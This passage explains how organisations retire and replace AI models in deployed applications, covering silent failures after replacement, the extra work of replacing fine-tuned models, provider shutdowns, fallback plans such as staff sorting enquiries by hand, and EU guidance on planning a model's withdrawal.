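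In about 8% of the genuine replacements, the application had failed silently. One program that identified dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. If the landlord's software treated failed requests as "routine", it would misclassify every gas leak report once the model was retired. The software should send any message without a valid label to a person and alert the owner.

Fine-tuned models are the hardest to replace. In Kim's data, replacing one took a median of 693 added lines of code, compared with 6 for an application that only sent instructions to a model. OpenAI shuts off fine-tuned models together with the base model they came from. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists six fine-tuned entries among the 17 model names in that shutdown. An organisation should therefore keep its training examples, though after January 6 it will need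 another provider or an open-weight model to use them.

The fallback has to be ready before anyone needs it. Software that can switch between providers isn't enough, since Kim found that applications with such a layer were about as late as those without one. Reverting to an earlier model also carries risk. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which tested models that judge search results, found that reverting after a successful upgrade can break more cases than the upgrade did. For many minor roles, the best fallback is the people who did the job before. The landlord could have staff sort enquiries by hand for one day every few months, which would show whether they still can and produce new marked cases for testing.

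The EU training text recommends planning the withdrawal before the system starts work. The plan should list every program and team that uses the model's output, so that nobody is left relying on labels it no longer produces. The owner can briefly run the replacement alongside the old model. The owner can then delete personal data the organisation no longer has reason to keep, including any in the model's saved notes. The text also advises recording the model's final performance and open problems. That record will be useful if someone later proposes another role for the model.
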